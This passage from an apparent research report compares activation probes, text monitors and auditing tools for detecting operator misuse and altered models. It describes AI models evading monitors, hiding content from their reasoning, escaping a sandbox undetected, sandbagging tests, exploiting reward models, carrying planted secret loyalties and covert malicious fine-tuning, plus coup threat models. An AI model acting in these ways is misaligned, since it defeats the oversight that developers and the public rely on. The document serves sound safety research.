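In the earlier example, a lawyer and a surveillance contractor send the same phone location records with the same request. Suppose 100 customers send this text, 90 of them lawyers with their client's consent and 10 of them contractors without it. From the text alone, a reader can conclude only that each customer has a 10% chance of being a contractor. The model uses the same weights for everyone, so it computes the same activations for all 100, apart from tiny rounding differences. A probe therefore gives them all the same score, and each customer's chance of being a contractor stays at 10%.

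The data processing inequality, which came up earlier for projects split across accounts, extends this to every case. As before, H is the hidden fact about the operator, T is all the text the model receives and A is the activations. I(H; T) measures how much knowing T reduces the uncertainty about H. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows", so I(H; A | T) is what the activations add for someone who already has the text. The proof takes three steps:

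1. The activations depend only on the text and on weights that are the same for every customer. Someone who already has the text therefore learns nothing more about H from the activations, so I(H; A | T) = 0.
2. The text and the activations together reveal the same total amount whichever the reader sees first: I(H; T) + I(H; A | T) = I(H; A) + I(H; T | A).
3. Since I(H; A | T) is zero, I(H; A) = I(H; T) − I(H; T | A). These quantities are never negative, so I(H; A) ≤ I(H; T).

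The two sides are equal only if the activations preserve everything in the text that bears on H. Otherwise the activations reveal less.

Written reasoning adds only randomness to the information in the text. A model normally picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning each time, but this randomness doesn't depend on who the customer is. Suppose the model writes that the request might be covert surveillance in 30 of the 100 conversations. On average, 27 of those 30 customers would be lawyers and 3 would be contractors, so the chance that any one of them is a contractor is still 10%.

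The argument applies only if the operator has not altered the model's weights and T includes everything the model processed, such as the system prompt, uploaded files, tool results and earlier messages. A monitor that reads only the latest message has only part of T, so activations could reveal something it missed. The argument also does not cover records that never reach the model, such as payment details and links to other accounts.

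### What a practical detector can extract

A practical text classifier may still miss a purpose that a stronger model has worked out. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) illustrate this difference in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They took probes trained on ordinary text and tested them on text in five ciphers, one of which replaces each character with a number. Someone who knows the cipher can recover every word, so the encoded text contains as much information as the original.

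The probes nevertheless scored an AUC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the unchanged probes scored about 0.99.

A model's processing can therefore make information much easier for a simple probe to extract. But the probe depends on what the model has inferred. If the model has not identified the names in a spreadsheet as those of opposition politicians, a probe for political surveillance will probably not detect it.

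Defenders of text monitoring can reply that a provider could give the text to the same model, or a stronger one, and ask what the project seems to be for. The model would then apply the same knowledge to the text, so how much a probe adds depends heavily on the text monitor researchers compare it with.

### Probes against simple text classifiers

Probes clearly outperform methods that only count words or letters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, an October 2026 study by Marios Tsatsos, tested probes on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both groups. For example, XSTest pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) with an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

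The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 AUC on types of prompt absent from their training data. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, scored 0.728. Given a randomly chosen unsafe prompt and a randomly chosen safe one, the probes would rank the unsafe prompt higher about nine times in ten, and the text classifier would do so about seven times in ten.

This is good evidence that the activations reflect more than vocabulary. However, the text-only classifier was trained on only a few hundred prompts, so it could not have learned what a Python process is. The probe used activations from a language model that had already learned this from a vast amount of text. The result therefore shows that understanding the text helps, but not that a capable reader of the text would have missed anything.

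The probes' lead over the text classifier also shrank on prompts from another source. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. For one of the four models, the difference was only 0.03, within the margin of error.

| Prompts in the second test | Share the probes flagged |
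|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

The probes reacted partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. This causes false alarms and could also make a probe miss surveillance by an operator, because a request for a web page that displays case files sounds routine even if the files are about dissidents.

The probes' thresholds also could not carry over from one set of prompts to the other. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A provider would therefore have to set the threshold using its own traffic, where it rarely knows for certain which operators are misusing the model.

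### How probes learn shortcuts

A probe can do well on a test by learning something that merely accompanies harm in the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one source of harmful prompts and one source of harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same sources, but only between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other sources.

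To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these prompts harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench prompts, they classified only about a fifth correctly. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 96%, so the probes had evidently been reacting to the phrasing.

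A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also did well on the original sources, usually scoring above 95%. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, did nearly as well as probes on the last layer. Both results suggest the original test was too easy to show whether a probe had learned anything about harm.

But when Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could therefore recognise the harm even where the probes had failed to extract it. The comparison slightly favours the models, because it used the original prompts and not the ones about bread. The probes also learned from only two sources, which differed in style, so they had little chance to learn a general idea of harm.

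Training a probe on more varied data helps, but the probe still does worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The harmful ones included direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

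Results varied widely around the average of 0.912. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of prompt injections against agents, but with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none. A probe with an excellent average could therefore still fail completely on the kind of misuse a provider most needs to find.

People can inspect what each sparse autoencoder feature responds to, but classifiers that use these features do not always outperform an ordinary probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, such a classifier scored only 0.838 on datasets it had not seen, well below the ordinary probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the features reached 76.2% accuracy and the ordinary probe 68.3%.

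The features did at least make the shortcuts visible. Fomin compared the weight a classifier gave to each feature with its weight after training without one of the datasets:

stability of a feature = lowest value of (weight without one dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 2 with all the training data but 0.1 without a particular collection of emails, its stability is 0.05. The feature was probably responding to that collection rather than to an attack. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma had a stability below 0.5. Removing them barely changed the results on Llama, because other features carried much the same information.

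The stability scores could still help a reviewer understand a flag. Fomin multiplies each feature's strength in a prompt by its weight and its stability, so unreliable features rank lower in the list of reasons. Under zero data retention, a provider could keep this list after discarding the prompt. A reviewer might then see that features for role-play and explosives had caused a flag, which is more informative than a score alone. Like a score, the list would disclose something about the customer's work. Researchers still need to test whether people find such explanations useful.

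Probes that score text as it appears, like Anthropic's, can also react too strongly to a few technical words. He, Sel and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, found that this happened even when the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text. The earlier training method had let one passage dominate, so they changed it to count the eight highest-scoring passages equally. They also penalised the probe when the suspicious parts of a harmless conversation had very uneven scores.

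At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe's detection rate was about 36% higher in relative terms than that of strong earlier designs. It still did worse in long professional conversations full of specialist vocabulary. A surveillance probe would probably have the same trouble with telecoms engineers, who discuss call records and SIM cards as part of their ordinary work.

### Probes against language models that read the text

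Comparing a probe with a language model that reads the prompt is a more demanding test. Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with the text classifier Llama Guard, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself when asked whether a prompt was malicious. The probe had not been trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| Type of prompt | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
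| Direct harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or other data, caught | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's tool results, caught | Not applicable | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe and the direct questioning used the same Llama model, so the large difference in their results on hidden instructions comes from how each method extracted what the model had computed. The model's activations may reflect something odd about the text even when its answer to a simple question doesn't mention it. Across four wordings of the question, the share of hidden instructions that Llama caught ranged from 11% to 93%, but the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of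 the hidden instructions, compared with 46% for the best usable wording.

This is some of the better evidence that activations can help a practical detector, but the probe was strongest against outsiders who hide instructions from an operator's agent. An operator who misuses a model generally makes the request directly, and Llama Guard caught far more direct requests than the probe did. Llama-3.1-8B is also much weaker than the models a frontier provider could use to read suspicious text.

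A fairer test trains both detectors for the same task. He, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a text classifier and compared it with their probe. They used a version of AUC, on a scale up to 100, that gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Subject | Probe | Fine-tuned text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.15 | 82.40 |
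| Chemical weapons | 76.33 | 66.39 |
| High-stakes conversations in general | 66.50 | 74.00 |

Neither the probe nor the text classifier was consistently better. The probe needed about 262,000 trained parameters, while the classifier added about 90 million, so the probe's main advantage was again that it needed less computation.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar balance when they trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The probe improved after they added examples from the datasets it would face, and eventually did better than asking Llama-3.3-70B directly, even though the probe was reading that model's activations. But high stakes are not the same as misuse, so such a probe could flag a doctor's question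 about a dangerous dose and miss an intelligence agency's request for a search page, which may look trivial.

As in Anthropic's system, averaging the scores of the probe and a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

In all these tests, people or language models labeled prompts as harmful or harmless by reading the text, so a perfect reader of the text would get every answer right. The tests cannot show whether a probe detects an operator's purpose when the text leaves it out. To test that, researchers would need cases labeled from other evidence, such as a court case or a later investigation of the account. They could then compare how soon a probe and a strong text monitor would have raised an alarm on the same conversations.

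### What written reasoning reveals about a request

People can read chain of thought, which gives it one practical advantage over activations. If the model writes that a list appears to contain dissidents, a reviewer can check the list. In Anthropic's case of the fraudulent dating apps, the model acknowledged a harm in some of its reasoning that it did not mention in its answers. But a model that accepts a false cover story can repeat it in its reasoning, as the hackers who posed as security testers showed.

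Reasoning can also be a poor guide to the answer that follows. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful prompts to open reasoning models and tried to predict whether each model would refuse. In one example, a model wrote that a task was illegal and that it should not help, then gave harmful instructions. Harmful reasoning also sometimes led to a safe answer.

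The researchers compared probes on the activations recorded during the reasoning with monitors that read the written words. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions of a safe answer that were correct) and recall (the share of safe answers found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For one of the models, the probe's F1 score was 69 to 74 out of 100 on three sets of prompts, while the best text monitor on each set scored 52 to 65. The probe also had the higher F1 on the other models the team tested. Results were more mixed on a second measure, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. On that measure, the probe scored 54.2 for one of the other models, and the best text monitor scored 61.1.

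The team also asked seven computer science graduate students to judge 60 examples. A probe trained on 100 examples outperformed both the students and GPT-4.1, which had been given the same 100. The students who had seen those examples did worse than the ones who hadn't, and later reported picking up on superficial patterns, such as the length of the reasoning.

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality. Chan and colleagues were predicting what the model would do, and the model's activations are part of the process that produces its answer, while an outside reader has to guess how this particular model behaves. Detecting misuse depends on different facts, such as whether the operator has consent forms or a court order, and these affect the activations only if they appear in the text.

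Every prompt in the study was harmful, so the probe did not have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe became fairly reliable about halfway through the reasoning, so its main use for a provider would be to stop a harmful answer before the operator receives it, which could also save computation. An investigator who only wants to know whether the model complied can wait a little longer and read the answer.

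### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

Much of the research on reading chains of thought is about models that misbehave, not people who misuse them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors could search a model's reasoning for "intent to misbehave", but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that this kind of monitoring might not remain possible. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a definition of monitorability based on how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an AI agent's actions, such as why the agent gave a particular answer.

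In many cases of misuse by an operator, the model does exactly what the operator asked. Claude did not need a secret plan of its own to build a phone surveillance platform for the consultant in Bamako. A monitor designed to detect deception by the model could find nothing wrong with such a conversation. To catch the misuse, it would have to detect what the model had inferred about the customer's purpose, and a high score for detecting deceptive models does not show that it can.

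Evidence about models is still relevant in one respect, because a monitor for either problem needs the model to write down its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers track an indicator for each. A weak monitor can miss the harm even when the other conditions hold.

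The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

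One of these properties is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. If this trend continues, written reasoning may become less informative as models improve.

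Recognizing that a list of names consists of opposition politicians probably takes much less effort than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could do it without writing anything about it. Activations might then be more useful than written reasoning, because a probe might detect the inference in them. None of the studies above tests a probe on unwritten inferences about an operator's purpose.

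AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI published no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test is evidence that capable agents can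 get past a monitor that sees only their actions, but it did not measure whether a monitor can recognise an abusive customer.

The test of whether a model can leave things out of its reasoning is the most relevant to operators, because they write the system prompt. A security agency could tell a model that its reasoning must never mention politics, ethnicity or the people in the agency's files. A monitor that read only the chain of thought might then see nothing but remarks about database design. But the agency would have to give the model that instruction as text, and few legitimate customers have a reason to ask a model to hide such things. A provider that also screened system prompts could treat the instruction as grounds for a review.

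## Operators who alter the model itself

The operators in the surveillance cases used the same model as everyone else and misused it through their requests. An operator can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can give it a hidden objective, which is a goal that its normal behaviour and documentation do not reveal. Researchers call this a secret loyalty if the goal is to advance the interests of a particular person, party or state.

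Identity checks and usage logs are poorly suited to finding a loyalty that someone has trained into a model. The people who talk to the altered model may be honest, and the person who altered it may be an employee of the developer with legitimate access to the training system. Usage logs will look normal if the loyalty affects only a few conversations, which may not have happened yet.

Activations are more promising when the operator has altered the model. The earlier argument, that activations cannot reveal more than the text, assumed that every customer uses the same weights. When the hidden fact is in the weights, two models can receive the same question and give the same harmless answer while computing different activations, so I(H; A | T) can be greater than zero. But the model's answers also depend on its weights, so an auditor who asks the right question can expose the loyalty without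 examining activations. How much activations add therefore depends on how hard that question is to find.

### The threat of secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious version of this threat in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that did their work and obeyed the plotters would remove this obstacle. The report treats hard-to-detect secret loyalties in AI systems as a key risk factor.

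The argument assumes that institutions will give AI systems so much responsibility that the systems' obedience could decide who governs. It also assumes that someone with control over training could plant a loyalty that works in situations the training didn't cover, and that this loyalty would survive testing by colleagues, customers and governments.

Each premise can be challenged. An army that keeps people in command of its weapons gives a disloyal model less power to hand over. Insiders would have to hide the training from colleagues who can read the same data. The plotters would need very reliable control over the AI. An online comment on *AI-enabled coups* notes that if AI systems seized a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person power, alignment would seem to be working. It adds that anyone attempting this would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people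 to control it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. These obstacles make a successful plot less likely, but a failed one could still be dangerous.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a limited form of secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

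The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger. On ordinary prompts, the altered models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the original models.

Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Testing every combination of 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. The results would also be hard to interpret. When the auditing agent knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest unaltered model's answers looked loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its altered version.

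Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. When 3.125% was harmful, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but one correct flag could lead to an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past data screening, and they did not test tools that read the models' internals.

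### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such tools in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it without being told what it was. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, by exploiting its flaws, whether or not the answers were good for the user.

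*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built a public replica. Those researchers trained the model on synthetic documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose the objective. The model had 52 separate habits that all served that one objective, so an auditor could find several odd habits without working out what connected them.

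*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams, which had different levels of access, found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the teams' success to inspecting which features were active, though it notes that this was one of several techniques in the game.

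People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, which lets researchers measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the altered model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

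Anthropic concluded that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one published example, the agent used a model's features to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation with the model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

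The original game included no innocent models, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added some. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of them trained to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three innocent ones.

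Probes were much more effective than questioning at detecting deception in one of the guilty models, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The auditors did slightly better when they could train the models themselves. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example of how to answer a test question restored its full performance. But this training also improved some innocent models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, when random guessing would average two or three.

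### Whether reading internals beats asking questions

Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through documents that described it and half through example conversations. They then trained all 56 not to confess.

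An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's weights or activations? | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
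| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Answers that begin with words the auditor has chosen | No | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best tool that reads or changes activations | Yes | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | Yes | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

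The three questioning tools worked this well only when another model wrote varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with features related to AI governance to guide it, and 15 with the tool that chooses the first words of an answer.

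Some tools made the agent worse. One was steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it answers, in this case to make it more honest. The steered models often confessed to bad behaviours they did not have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

The introspection adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights. Shenoy and colleagues train it on many altered models whose behaviour they know, so that it learns to make an unfamiliar model describe what that model was trained to do. In their tests, the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best questioning tool, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point. With the adapter, the replica of Anthropic's model revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal behind them. *WaXup* (2026) improves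 the method by also training the adapter on blends of altered models, though this helps little with models that are very different from the training examples.

Steering has also improved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models that had learned from documents, up from 42% to 44% without steering. However, the best questioning tool had already scored 83% to 87% on the same kinds of model, which were the easier half of the benchmark. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested outperformed ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

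Other studies reached similar results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a codeword or the user's gender. Tools that read the models' internals helped an auditor guess the secret, but choosing the first words of the model's answer worked better. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) have not clearly helped auditing agents.

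Internals should matter most when the model's own words are useless. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some did not explain it, and some confidently gave a false one. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

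improvement in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions the auditor has already seen, and V is the model's explanation. If W adds no information about Y beyond what D, V and X provide, the tool cannot raise accuracy. If it adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

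When the model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool that read its internals. When its explanations were false or missing, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These tools used gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the decision. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the other tools mostly reflected what was in the input, such as a car's colour, rather than which details determined the decision.

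Tools that read a model's internals do not consistently work better than questioning the model. The evidence for the hidden objective is in the weights, but current tools extract only part of it, and auditors have trouble recognising what matters in the tools' output. A probe did better most clearly in the sandbagging game, but even there the auditors could not trust its results.

### How closely the test models resemble real ones

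These success rates depend heavily on how researchers make the altered models. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give models the same harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and kept its strength similar. The quirk was still far easier to find in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's normal training, as a developer's insiders might. It was harder still to find in models trained to imitate another altered model.

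Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training can also make hidden behaviour harder to read, because it can damage a model's general abilities. They examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A competently made secret loyalty could therefore be easier or harder to find than the test models suggest.

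*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours would also find ones that arise naturally. This uncertainty matters less for secret loyalties, because those are planted too.

### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

A customer can also alter a model without working for its developer. Some providers let customers upload training examples, then fine-tune a model on them and run it for the customer. A customer could use this service to remove the model's refusals. The provider can check the training data, the fine-tuned weights and the new model's behaviour.

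Checking the data means screening each example for harmful content, much as Claude Haiku did for Lamerton and Roger. This will catch a customer who uploads openly harmful answers, but it may miss covert malicious fine-tuning, in which every example is either harmless or encoded. The provider could refuse data it cannot read, but it would then turn away some legitimate customers.

The provider holds both the original model and the altered one, so it can run the same text through both and compare their activations. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which amplifying the average difference in activations was often enough to reveal what a narrowly trained model had learned. The method worked less well when the training data also included unrelated material, as a real customer's data might.

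Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on nine models that had gone through covert malicious fine-tuning, with five runs per model and five guesses per run. The adapter led to a correct guess in 57.8% of the runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. It revealed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but not that they used a code. That would be enough for a provider to withhold a model until the customer explained the change. But false alarms could be a problem. In a related test, the adapter described sandbagging in 33% of its answers about two sandbagging models and in 15.8% of its answers about models that did not sandbag.

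Behavioural tests would probably miss these nine models, which acted normally unless a request was in code. Probes might help once such a model is in use. The cipher experiment by He, Sel and colleagues suggests that a customer who teaches a hosted model a code might also enable the provider's probe to work on coded requests, as long as the training does not disrupt the probe.

### When the suspect holds the weights

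A provider can run all these checks on a model it hosts. If the operator has its own copy, the provider cannot inspect the weights or training data. Suspects who work for the developer may be the ones deciding what an auditor sees. Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, before a model's release, outside auditors could generally only question it, despite calls for deeper access.

Developers also audit themselves. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing process on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the test assumed an honest auditor, so the result offers little reassurance that an audit would catch a loyalty planted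 by someone who can influence it.

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards. The most successful questioning tools in *AuditBench* work without the weights, but they need an interface that lets the auditor choose the first words of an answer or have the model continue raw text. Many chat products do not allow this. If developers offered auditors such an interface, auditors could achieve most of the success measured so far, at much less risk than if developers shared the weights.

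A developer could also show the auditor a clean model and deploy a different one. To prevent this, the auditor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number, and check it against the model in use. That requires access to the computers that run the model, which a military operator might refuse, as Italy refused Paragon's help with its logs.

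The training data presents a similar problem. Searching it was key to Anthropic's auditing game, and screening it exposed the loyalty that questioning had missed. But an insider who controls the records could remove the harmful examples before an auditor arrives. To detect later deletions, an independent party would have to keep a copy of the data during training, or at least a fingerprint of each batch.
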